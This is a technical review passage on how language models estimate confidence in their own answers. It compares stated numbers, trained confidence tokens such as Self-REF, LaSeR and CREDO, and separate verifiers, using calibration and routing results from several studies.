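Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found the same pattern in GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models. They asked each model for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100, using questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most frequent made up 78% to 92% of the numbers it gave. Gemini gave 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

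Dai and Wang had turned sampling off, so random variation can't explain the bunching. The models seem biased toward familiar round numbers. The bias persisted on scales with unusual limits, such as 0 to 73, and the models' confidence still stayed near the top of a scale from 60 to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 helped a little, raising GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to 0.95 on a measure of how efficiently confidence separates right from wrong answers, where 1 is ideal. Even on the standard scale, the six models had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, so a few values can still rank answers fairly well, though they give an operator few places to set a threshold.

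### Confident and unconfident tokens

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, trained a readout with ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, Self-REF, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for "confident" and one for "unconfident". The model first answers all the training questions. A program appends the confident token to the right answers and the unconfident token to the wrong ones, and the model trains on the results. As in CalibSFT, the loss leaves out the text of the wrong answers. In use, the score is

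P(confident) / (P(confident) + P(unconfident)).

Developers can also drop some of the wrong answers from the training set, which may shift the scores. If a model is right 60% of the time and developers keep only half of its wrong answers, 75% of the training examples end with the confident token. The model learns that share, so its scores are too high even if they rank the answers well. Fine-tuning also changes the model's answers, but the labels still describe its answers from before fine-tuning.

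The main test was routing, in which a small model answers every question and a system sends the questions with the lowest-scoring answers to a larger model. Chuang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the small model and Llama-3-70B as the large one, and measured what share of the questions had to go to the large model for the pair to match the large model's accuracy. They compared Self-REF with the probability of the answer itself, taken from a fine-tuned model, and with a confidence number that a model without fine-tuning wrote on request.

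| Test | Self-REF | Answer's probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 39% | 90% | 100% |
| OpenbookQA, elementary science | 49% | 70% | 75% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 65% | 70% | 92% |
| MedQA, medical examinations | 40% | 80% | 100% |

On MMLU, routing 39% of the questions halved the average time per token compared with using the large model for everything. With Mistral-7B as the small model, between 50% and 75% of questions had to be routed. The small models had trained on the tasks and the large model had not, which made the large model easier to match. The numbers in the last column came from a model with no confidence training, so the comparison doesn't show that a readout beats the stated confidence of a model trained to give it.

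Better calibration didn't always mean better routing. On MMLU, Self-REF had an ECE of 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the answer's probability, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.32 against 0.21. The Brier scores are hard to interpret, because a perfectly calibrated mark can't score above 0.25 under the usual definition, yet Self-REF scored 0.40 on GSM8K with an ECE of 0.02. The routing test chose thresholds that sent a fixed share of the questions to the large model, so only the order of the scores affected routing.

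Chuang and colleagues also removed the correct choice from half of the questions in two multiple-choice tests. Self-REF was not trained on questions with no correct choice, but its scores were better at identifying them than those of all the other methods. It still made confident mistakes on technical questions, including one about the number of clock cycles a processor needed.

### One token that the model almost never writes

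LaSeR uses a single reserved token, z. Yang and colleagues score a solution y to a problem x by

s = β(log π(z | x, y) − c),

where π(z | x, y) is the probability of z immediately after the end of the solution, c is roughly the logarithm of that probability before training, and β is a positive constant. The model trains to give a score of 1 to right solutions and 0 to wrong ones.

The formula comes from a reinforcement learning problem that LaSeR never has to run. Suppose the model judged its solution by writing one token, z for "right" or z′ for "wrong". The verdict earns 1 if it agrees with a checker, and any other token earns 0. As is common, the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A known result gives the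 best possible probability for each token v,

π(v | x, y) = π_ref(v | x, y) × exp(r(v)/β) / Z,

where r(v) is the token's reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(v) = β log(π(v | x, y) / π_ref(v | x, y)) + β log Z.

For the token z, the reward is 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, so computing the right-hand side would show whether the solution is right. Two approximations let a program do this efficiently.

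The derivation first sets Z to 1, so that the last term disappears. The exact value is

Z = 1 + π_ref(correct verdict) × (exp(1/β) − 1).

An unused token has a reference probability of about e⁻²³. With β = 0.1, Z exceeds 1 by only about 2 in a million, so treating Z as 1 is very accurate. The approximation would fail with an ordinary word such as "Yes", whose reference probability was about e⁻⁹·¹ for Qwen2.5-7B. Z would then be about 3.4 and the missing term about 0.12, a large error on a scale from 0 to 1.

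The other approximation replaces log π_ref(z | x, y) with the constant c, which avoids running the reference model. Yang and colleagues measured this log-probability on 300 solutions. It averaged −23.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and −24.9 for OctoThinker-3B, with a standard deviation of 1.18. They set c to −23 and −25. Multiplied by β, the standard deviations become 0.004 and 0.12 on the score, so the constant is almost exact for Qwen but rather rough for OctoThinker. Using the constant made no difference to the results in a test with Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a relative of Qwen2.5-7B.

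LaSeR then adds the squared error (s − a)² to the RLVR loss, with a weight of 0.1, instead of solving the original problem, and no longer needs the token z′. The squared error is lowest when the score equals the probability that the solution is right, as with the Brier score. LaSeR's score is therefore a form of confidence, although the formula describes an ideal judge that always knows whether a solution is right, which a real model does not.

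The table shows the probability that z needs for three scores when c is −23.

| Score | Log-probability, β = 0.1 | Probability | Log-probability, β = 0.05 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23 | 1 in 10 billion | −23 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.5 | −18 | 1 in 66 million | −13 | 2 in a million |
| 1 | −13 | 2 in a million | −3 | 5 in 100 |

With β = 0.1, a model that is sure of its solution would write z only about twice in a million attempts. The program reads the probability after the solution has ended, so users wouldn't see the token anyway. The low probability matters because the model uses the same weights to write solutions, and large changes to its predictions can disturb those solutions. Yang and colleagues report that β = 0.05 is small enough to harm reasoning. When they used the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which pushes the probability of z toward 1 after right solutions, the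 model's reward on mathematics problems fell markedly during training.

### LaSeR's effect on reasoning

The score can also contribute to the reward. Checkers sometimes reject a correct answer because of its format, and a graded score distinguishes between responses that the checker treats as equal. After an initial period in which the model only learns to produce the score, LaSeR computes 90% of each response's advantage from the checker's verdict and 10% from the score. The table gives the average accuracy on mathematics tests.

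| Model | RLVR | LaSeR | LaSeR with the score left out of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 45.4% |

The gains range from 0.5 to 2 points, small enough that they could be ordinary variation between training runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, training the score without using it in the reward slightly lowered accuracy. The results are better evidence that LaSeR does little harm to reasoning than that it improves reasoning.

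Training still needs the checker's verdict. When Yang and colleagues continued training a partly trained model's answers using only its own scores, training collapsed after about 60 steps.

The effect on self-assessment was much larger. Yang and colleagues measured it with the harmonic mean of the share of right solutions that a model accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, this was 39% when the RLVR model judged its solutions under a second prompt and 78% with LaSeR's score. The score's ECE averaged 0.09 over five tests. Its AUROC among solutions to the same problem, which is what matters for best-of-N selection, was 0.72.

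Part of this ability may come from using length as a clue to correctness. Among solutions to the same problem, shorter ones tended to have higher scores, with an average rank correlation of −0.42 between score and length. Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are often longer, but a model that relied on length would overrate short wrong solutions.

LaSeR worked less well outside mathematics, even when the training covered other subjects. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on questions from many fields and used a small language model to check the answers. The AUROC among answers to the same question was 0.61 on one test and 0.58 on another, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They suspect that the checker's errors and the model's weaker knowledge of these subjects caused this.

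*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a related design. It inserts a reserved token that switches on a small set of extra weights, and a small added network then computes a correctness score from the model's stored intermediate results. The score is available at any point in a solution, so a system can abandon low-scoring attempts early. Because it uses extra weights, the method falls between a quality mark and a separate verifier.

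### How CREDO trains a pair of tokens

CREDO uses the same kind of score as Self-REF but trains it during reinforcement learning, on the answers the model is currently giving. The model writes a solution, then an analysis of what might be wrong, then a marker that opens a slot for the confidence. At the slot, a program reads the raw scores z_H and z_L of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, before the softmax. The mark is

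c = σ(z_H − z_L) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_H − z_L))).

The confidence c equals the probability of the high token divided by the sum of both tokens' probabilities. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and about 0.8 when z_H is higher by 1.4.

Fan and colleagues train the mark c by minimizing (c − t)². The target t, taken from DCPO, is the average of the response's own outcome and the share of right answers among the eight responses to the question. DCPO uses the absolute difference, which can reward a mark that is too high. The squared difference avoids this because its expected value is lowest when the mark equals the average target.

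The mixed target still makes the marks too cautious when a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this bias and accept it because mixing reduces the target's variance to about a third. When the response's own outcome was the only target, the ECE was slightly worse in mathematics (0.101, against 0.094 with the mixed target) and better in programming (0.034 against 0.052).

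Training uses a different signal for each of three parts of the response: the solution, the analysis and the mark. The solution receives a reward of 1 if it is correct, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the whole response has the required format. The analysis receives 1 − (t − c)² if the response is correctly formatted, so training favors analyses that lead to accurate marks. The mark is trained with the exact gradient of its squared error. As in DCPO, a poor confidence estimate doesn't lower the reward for a good solution.

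The mark also affects how much the model learns from each solution. Fan and colleagues measure surprise as s = |a − c| and multiply the solution's advantage by

w = 1 + κ(s − average s in the group),

with κ = 0.25 in mathematics and 0.5 in programming. Suppose seven of eight solutions are right, one is wrong and all have a mark of 0.9. The wrong one has a surprise of 0.9 and the others 0.1, so in mathematics its weight is 1.175 and theirs is 0.975. An unexpected success also gets extra weight.

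### Results in mathematics and programming

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on mathematics and on programming problems, with three training runs for each method. The mathematics results are averages over seven test sets, and the programming results are averages over four.

| Mathematics | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.9% | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
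| RLVR | 70.6% | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

| Programming | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.5% | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 58.1% | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | 55.3% | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| DCPO | 57.6% | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| CREDO | 60.0% | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

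CREDO had the best average on every measure. In mathematics, its lead was much larger than the variation between runs. In programming, the difference between its ECE and RLCR's was small enough to be chance. With smaller models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, CREDO also came first in mathematics, though with one run each.

DCPO may have performed worse in this comparison than it can. Its ECE in mathematics was 0.22, whereas Ma and colleagues had measured 0.13 and Wang, Luo and colleagues 0.12 with the same base model on somewhat different tests. Wang, Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to use more of the scale before RLCR, and its stated numbers then reached an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.86. Stated numbers can therefore match CREDO's calibration in mathematics, at least when results from separate experiments are compared, but they haven't matched its ranking.

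### Averaging the digits

CREDO differs from the other methods in how it produces and trains the mark. To separate the effects of these two differences, Fan and colleagues took the finished RLVR, RLCR and DCPO models and replaced each sampled number with an average weighted by the probabilities of its digits. In the example at the start of this section, this would turn a random 0.6 or 0.8 into a steady 0.7. The answers stayed the same. Each cell gives the result for the sampled number, then for the average.

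| Model | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, programming | ECE, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.78, 0.86 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.75, 0.83 | 0.18, 0.16 |
| RLCR | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| DCPO | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.78, 0.85 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| CREDO, for comparison | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.06 |

Averaging improved the ranking in every case, by up to 0.09, so the digit probabilities contain information that the written number leaves out. In programming, it made DCPO match CREDO. But it barely changed the calibration, and in mathematics the gap to CREDO remained wide. A model that puts nearly all its probability on 0.9 has an average close to 0.9, whether or not 0.9 is justified.

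The Brier scores suggest that sampling variance matters little in practice. Averaging removes the variance but improved the trained models' Brier scores by less than 0.01, except for RLVR in programming, where the gain was 0.02. The comparison also omits an easy alternative. A developer could use questions with known answers to fit a correction that maps the averaged numbers to observed accuracy. This correction would keep the improved ranking and might remove much of the calibration error.

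Training on the averaged digits didn't work either. When Fan and colleagues replaced CREDO's pair of tokens with the digit average and kept the rest of the method, the ECE in mathematics was 0.25 and the AUROC was 0.67. They conclude that digits give a weaker training signal. ConfTuner's results with Llama and Ministral suggest that the loss may also matter. ConfTuner penalizes each possible number for its own error, whereas the digit version of CREDO only required the average to match the target. A model could therefore satisfy that loss by splitting its probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

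Keeping the two tokens but training them only through the reward gave an ECE of 0.26, so the exact gradient seems to matter. Fan and colleagues trained a model with ordinary RLVR and added a small classifier that learned to predict correctness at the same position. This simpler method came close to CREDO in mathematics, with an ECE of 0.11 and an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.09 and 0.93 for CREDO in the same single-run comparison. In programming, the classifier's ECE was 0.13 and CREDO's was 0.05.

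### Which parts of CREDO matter

Fan and colleagues also removed one part of CREDO at a time, with one training run for each version.

| Version | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | Accuracy, programming | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 75.3% | 0.09 | 61.4% | 0.05 |
| No regression on the mark | 69.6% | 0.24 | 61.1% | 0.17 |
| No analysis | 70.9% | 0.10 | 58.7% | 0.05 |
| Analysis without its own reward | 69.6% | 0.10 | 57.6% | 0.05 |
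| No extra weight for surprises | 72.1% | 0.12 | 57.2% | 0.05 |

The regression is clearly responsible for the calibration, but the source of the higher accuracy is harder to identify. Removing almost any part of the method lowered accuracy by several points, even parts that seem to have little to do with solving problems. The weighting for surprises is also mild, changing an advantage by at most 25% in mathematics. Adding it to RLCR raised mathematics accuracy by about 2 points, and adding it to DCPO made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues attribute this to stated numbers bunching together, which gives most responses in a group the same weight.

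Accuracy depends sharply on the weight of the regression loss, which is another reason for caution. The complete version uses a weight of 0.03 and solves 75.3% of the mathematics problems, compared with 71.5% at 0.01 and 70.8% at 0.05. Programming peaks at the same weight, at 61.4%, with about 58% on either side. Nothing in the method predicts such a narrow optimum, so the chosen setting may have been partly lucky. The mathematics result held up over three runs, but the single runs can't establish how much each part contributes. Calibration varied much less, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.12 in mathematics at every positive weight tested.

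### Thresholds for selective answering

A system that withholds its least confident answers can set a threshold only between two different values of the mark. Fan and colleagues counted the usable thresholds for each method and measured accuracy when the system gave only the most confident 50% or 80% of its answers.

| Method | Mathematics, thresholds | Accuracy at 50% | Accuracy at 80% | Programming, thresholds | Accuracy at 50% | Accuracy at 80% |
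|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 71.2% | 70.5% | 16 | 57.2% | 47.8% |
| RLVR | 21 | 92.7% | 91.5% | 17 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| RLCR | 15 | 95.2% | 91.0% | 12 | 80.9% | 60.8% |
| DCPO | 22 | 95.8% | 94.1% | 10 | 86.3% | 67.9% |
| CREDO | 372 | 98.6% | 96.2% | 932 | 88.5% | 68.6% |

In mathematics, when a system gives only half of its answers, 1.4% of those given are wrong with CREDO and 4.8% with RLCR. CREDO also solved more of the problems, so its lower error rate reflects both better answers and better marks.

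In mathematics, the untrained model had more thresholds than RLCR but far less useful marks, so the number of thresholds doesn't by itself measure quality. Even CREDO's 372 values leave many ties among more than 5,000 answers, perhaps because the computer rounds the probabilities. Finer marks help most when an operator wants the system to give only a small share of its answers. In programming, DCPO gave its highest number to about half of all answers, so a threshold can't pick out the safest quarter. When the system gave 80% of its answers and withheld only the weakest, DCPO's few values were nearly as good as CREDO's hundreds.

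## The model's own mark compared with a separate verifier

An operator who wants to withhold doubtful answers can read the model's own quality mark or run a separate verifier on each answer. The mark takes less compute, but a model that has just made a mistake may be a poor judge of it. Experiments support this concern for models that weren't trained to judge answers. Models with that training do much better, and in several comparisons they came close to separate verifiers of the same size.

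### Two questions about one answer

A verifier estimates whether an answer is good, regardless of who wrote it, whereas a confidence estimate is the chance that a particular model is right in cases like this one. Han and colleagues define confidence relative to the model, so they reject copying confidence labels from a stronger model, whose uncertainty may differ from that of the model being trained.

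The difference between a model's own mark and a separate verifier's score matters only when the checker can't determine whether the answer is right. Any checker that multiplies 89 by 97 can confirm that the product is 8,633, whoever gave the answer. But if the question is the birth year of an obscure painter and the checker doesn't know it, the checker can only estimate how often such answers are right. For a verifier trained on answers from many models that were right 30% of the time, 0.3 is a calibrated score. If the model in use gets 70% of such questions right, its own calibrated mark is 0.7, which is the figure an operator who runs only this model needs.

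A separate network can also learn to estimate one model's chance of being right if it is trained on that model's graded answers, as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier for school mathematics was. A model that learns to judge its own work gains some general skill at checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* reports that models trained to judge their own solutions could also judge those of another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

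### Tests and proof checkers

A learned verifier is another network with its own gaps in knowledge. A test suite provides different evidence because it runs the program and compares the output with results specified in advance. The generator could only predict what its code would do, and it may have misunderstood the task. A test suite can still pass a faulty program if no test covers the fault.

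A proof checker such as Lean applies fixed rules of logic to every step, so it rejects an invalid argument however persuasive it is. It doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what the user meant to ask. Within that limit, its result is far more reliable than any mark the model gives its own proof, and the only reason to consult the mark first would be to save the compute needed to run the checker.

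For most questions nobody has a test suite or a formal proof, so the realistic alternative to the mark is a learned verifier.

### The shared-error argument

The argument against self-marking is that the same weights produce both the answer and the mark, so a false belief that causes a wrong answer is likely to make that answer look right afterwards. According to this argument, a separate verifier has different faults and should therefore catch mistakes that the model's own mark misses.

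*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are especially lenient toward their own errors. Six open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged the other five models' wrong answers, with no indication of which model had written them. After adjustment for lenient judges and for errors that all the models tended to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. At those odds, a judge that accepted half of another model's errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

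When the models solved the questions again without seeing their wrong answers, they gave the same answer or a compatible one 79% of the time, so seeing the proposed answer was not the main problem.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern in text. They studied 37 models on nine tasks and measured the gain from a verifier as

gain = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all answers.

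Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a verifier in another model family. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more readily one accepted the other's mistakes. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One reason may be that newer models already check their work as they solve a problem, so they may well miss any remaining errors when they check again. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

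Verification helped more with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than with factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

These experiments all prompted models to judge without training them to do so. Training on graded answers addresses this weakness because every confident mistake in the data is labeled 0. LaSeR's large gain in self-assessment came from this kind of training. The evidence for the shared-error argument is therefore strong for untrained self-judgment but has little bearing on trained marks.

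A separate verifier may share some of the generator's faults. A classifier built from the same base model has learned from the same pretraining text, including any false statements in it. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from the same family as the generator helped less than those from other families.

Even unrelated models share many errors. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-4B wrote solutions to programming problems, and then Qwen and Google's Gemma-4-E4B scored them. For every pair of one right and one wrong solution, the researchers checked whether each model ranked the right one higher. Qwen ranked about 23% of the pairs incorrectly. Gemma ranked roughly a third of those correctly (7.7% of all pairs) and made the same mistake as Qwen on the rest. In another 6.2% of all pairs, only Qwen had the right order.

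### Whether a model has inside information

Supporters of self-marking can reply that the model has access to the internal state that produced the answer, while an outside verifier has only the text. Damani and colleagues suggest shared representations as one of three possible reasons why RLCR's calibration carried over to new subjects better than the classifiers' did.

One way to test whether a model has inside information that helps it judge its own answers is to train it and a second model to predict which of those answers are correct, using the same graded examples. If it has such information, it should predict better than the second model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) made such comparisons across five model families, with sizes from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and found no consistent advantage for the model that wrote the answers, with or without this training.

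*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions of behavior. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned from data about both models, and each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. This result may not apply to predictions of correctness, and earlier studies of whether models have inside information about themselves had mixed results.

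*Masked by Consensus* (2026) points out that comparing a model's self-assessment with another model's prediction can miss knowledge that a model has about itself. Models often fail on the same questions, so an outside model can use its own difficulty with a question to predict another model's failure. But when a model did predict its own correctness better than others could, it was also better at predicting other models' correctness. This suggests that it was a better judge in general, not that it had special knowledge of itself.

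The lack of a clear advantage weakens the case for self-marking, but it doesn't strengthen the shared-error argument. If shared weights still seriously impaired self-marking after training, a model should predict itself less accurately than another model with the same data does. In the test with Qwen and Llama, self-prediction and prediction by the other model were equally accurate.

### Combining two imperfect checkers

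A separate verifier can be useful even if it is no better than the model's own mark. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. Its mark and a separate verifier each accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Used alone, either one accepts 630 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so 87.5% of the accepted answers are right.

If the verifier always agrees with the mark, running it adds nothing. If their errors are independent, both accept 81% of the right answers (567) but only 9% of the wrong ones (27), so 95.5% of the answers that both accept are right. The table also includes a case in between, where both accept 60 of the wrong answers. For the AUROC and Brier score, a program assigns each combination of verdicts the true probability that an answer receiving it is right.

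| Invented example | Wrong answers accepted by both | Accuracy of answers accepted by both | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical errors, same as one checker alone | 90 | 87.5% | 0.80 | 0.131 |
| Partly shared errors | 60 | 90.4% | 0.86 | 0.102 |
| Independent errors | 27 | 95.5% | 0.90 | 0.095 |

The operator gets higher accuracy but gives fewer answers, 594 instead of 720 in the independent case. The two checkers disagree on 252 answers, half of which are right, and these are good candidates for human review. The overlap between Qwen and Gemma suggests that real pairs of checkers are closer to the middle row than to the last row.

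### RLCR against a second copy of the model

Damani and colleagues compared the RLCR model with two separate classifiers that also started from Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the classifiers to predict whether the RLVR model's solutions were right, one with logarithmic loss and the other with squared error.

| Method | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE | Brier | AUROC, mathematics | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
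| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| RLCR after supervised warm-up | – | – | – | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Classifier, logarithmic loss | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Classifier, squared error | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was slightly ahead on every measure. With 1,000 test questions, an AUROC difference of 0.03 could be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude that the two approaches ranked answers about equally well. Without its written analysis, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.23, about the same as the classifiers.

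In mathematics, the classifiers ranked answers much better than plain RLCR. RLCR caught up only after the warm-up on DeepSeek-R1's analyses. The classifiers had no such outside help in learning to check answers.

The classifiers scored the RLVR model's solutions, while the RLCR model scored its own. The two models had similar accuracy, so this probably made little difference. The classifiers also need more compute, since each is a second 7-billion-parameter model.

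The comparison shows that a mark can match a separate classifier of equal size, but not what a more independent verifier would achieve, because both used the same base model. By contrast, the Google translator's mark, which came from a smaller model imitating a judge, performed well below that judge.

### LaSeR against outside reward models

Yang and colleagues compared LaSeR's token readout with four reward models on solutions from a LaSeR-trained version of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. Three of the reward models were existing ones for mathematics. The researchers trained the fourth from the same starting model as LaSeR, using 500,000 solutions by the model under test. The measure is again the harmonic mean of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected.

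| Scorer | Average of five tests | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 47.9% | 56.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 75.9% | 86.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 76.8% | 86.8% | 71.0% |
| Reward model from the same starting model | 78.9% | 85.9% | 73.8% |
| LaSeR's own score | 77.6% | 87.2% | 64.6% |

LaSeR did slightly better on average than a reward model ten times its size and slightly worse than the reward model trained on its own solutions. It beat the second reward model on three of the five tests and fell behind mainly on the 2024 AIME. That test has 30 problems, and fewer than a fifth of the solutions were right, so the result there may depend on a few problems.

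The measure depends on each scorer's cut-off between right and wrong. A reward model trained on other models' solutions could rank these solutions well but still score badly because its cut-off is in the wrong place. LaSeR and the reward model built from the same starting model had both learned from solutions like those in the test. Their lead may come from learning how often the model that wrote the solutions is right, rather than from better checking.

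Nor does verification accuracy settle which scorer would be best for choosing among solutions, since that depends on ranking.

### Asking the same model again

Asking a model to judge its own answer in a second prompt requires neither training nor another model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (May 2026) examined when this helps. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions and then judged whether their answers were correct. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

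The study compared this judgment with two scores that need no second prompt. These are the average and the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer option's tokens. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Model | ARC, average | ARC, sum | ARC, second prompt | TruthfulQA, average | TruthfulQA, sum | TruthfulQA, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
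| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The second prompt helped most when Qwen2.5-7B answered science questions. When the system gave only the highest-scoring half of its answers, 12% were wrong with the second prompt, 15% with the sum and 36% with the average. But when it gave 80% of its answers, the sum had the lowest error rate, at 24% compared with 27% for the second prompt. The sum sometimes selects a different answer, so these error rates reflect the answers as well as the confidence scores.

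On TruthfulQA, the sum beat the second prompt for every model. A model that has learned a common misconception is likely to judge it correct on review, which would fit the shared-error argument, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. TinyLlama's judgments were worse than guessing. Rewording the request to ask Qwen2.5-1.5B to audit the answer raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

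The models in this study chose from given options instead of writing answers. In *Score × Decoder* (2026), Cheng, Lin and Yang tested a second prompt on written solutions, using two versions of Qwen3-1.7B and 100 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. Among the scores that needed no training, the second prompt was usually the best at ranking solutions to the same problem. It took roughly twice as much computation per solution as scores based on token probabilities.

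### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

Separate verifiers and self-assessment were already converging in 2024. Until then, a typical verifier was a language model retrained as a classifier, which read a solution and produced only a score. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This let the model write out a step-by-step check before its verdict. In most experiments, they averaged the scores from 32 such checks.

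In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with a 20% discount for buying both. The solution treated $10 as the price of both together and gave $8 instead of $16. A conventional verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the verifier that reasoned before scoring gave it 0.0015.

In the main test, a verifier with 9 billion parameters chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an earlier Google model. This raised the share of school mathematics problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The verifier was trained on written checks from a language model that had been given a reference solution, so it could learn from better-informed criticism than would be available in use.

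Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues also trained the verifier to write correct solutions, by minimizing

loss = verification loss + λ × solution loss,

where λ sets the balance between the two tasks. A single set of weights thus learned both to solve and to judge. The verdict still required a separate prompt, and in the main test the solutions came from another model. RLCR, LaSeR and similar methods removed both requirements.

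### Comparisons at equal cost

Thirty-two written checks per solution are expensive, and the same money could buy more solutions. Buvanesh and colleagues therefore compared methods by their total cost in dollars. Their method, SCORPIO, repeatedly divides a model's solutions into random groups of four and has the same model score the solutions in each group together.

One experiment compared self-assessment with a separate verifier. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, started many solutions to each problem, and a program abandoned those with the lowest scores before they were finished. The experiment tested three scoring methods. DeepConf used the model's token probabilities, SCORPIO used the model's judgments under a second prompt, and ThinkPRM was a separate trained verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The DeepConf runs started twice as many solutions as the others to keep the amount of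 computation comparable.

On the 2024 AIME, DeepConf's signal, which takes little compute, reached about the same peak accuracy as SCORPIO. On programming problems, SCORPIO scored 10 percentage points higher than the better of DeepConf and ThinkPRM. ThinkPRM did less well there, probably because its training data was mathematical. A separate verifier is therefore not necessarily a better use of compute, especially outside the subject it was trained on. The experiment did not include a trained mark such as LaSeR's.

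Spending more on self-judgment has diminishing returns, and a simple decomposition explains why. Let p be the probability that the model scores a particular wrong solution at least as high as a particular right one. Then

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The second term measures inconsistency and is zero when the model always puts the two solutions in the same order, even if that order is wrong. The first term is zero only when the model reliably prefers the right solution. Averaging more judgments shrinks the second term but can't correct a consistent preference for the wrong solution. After 20 rounds of scoring, the first term accounted for 66% to 87% of the error, and Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that its share would reach 91% to 99% with unlimited rounds.

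Changing the judge helped more. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's solutions to problems from a student mathematics tournament, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 17% to 7%, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 67.6% to 75.0%. The gain can't be attributed to independence alone, because the new judge was also a more capable model and a larger Qwen model improved the results too. At the prices used in the study, GPT-OSS-20B cost less per token than Qwen3.5-4B.

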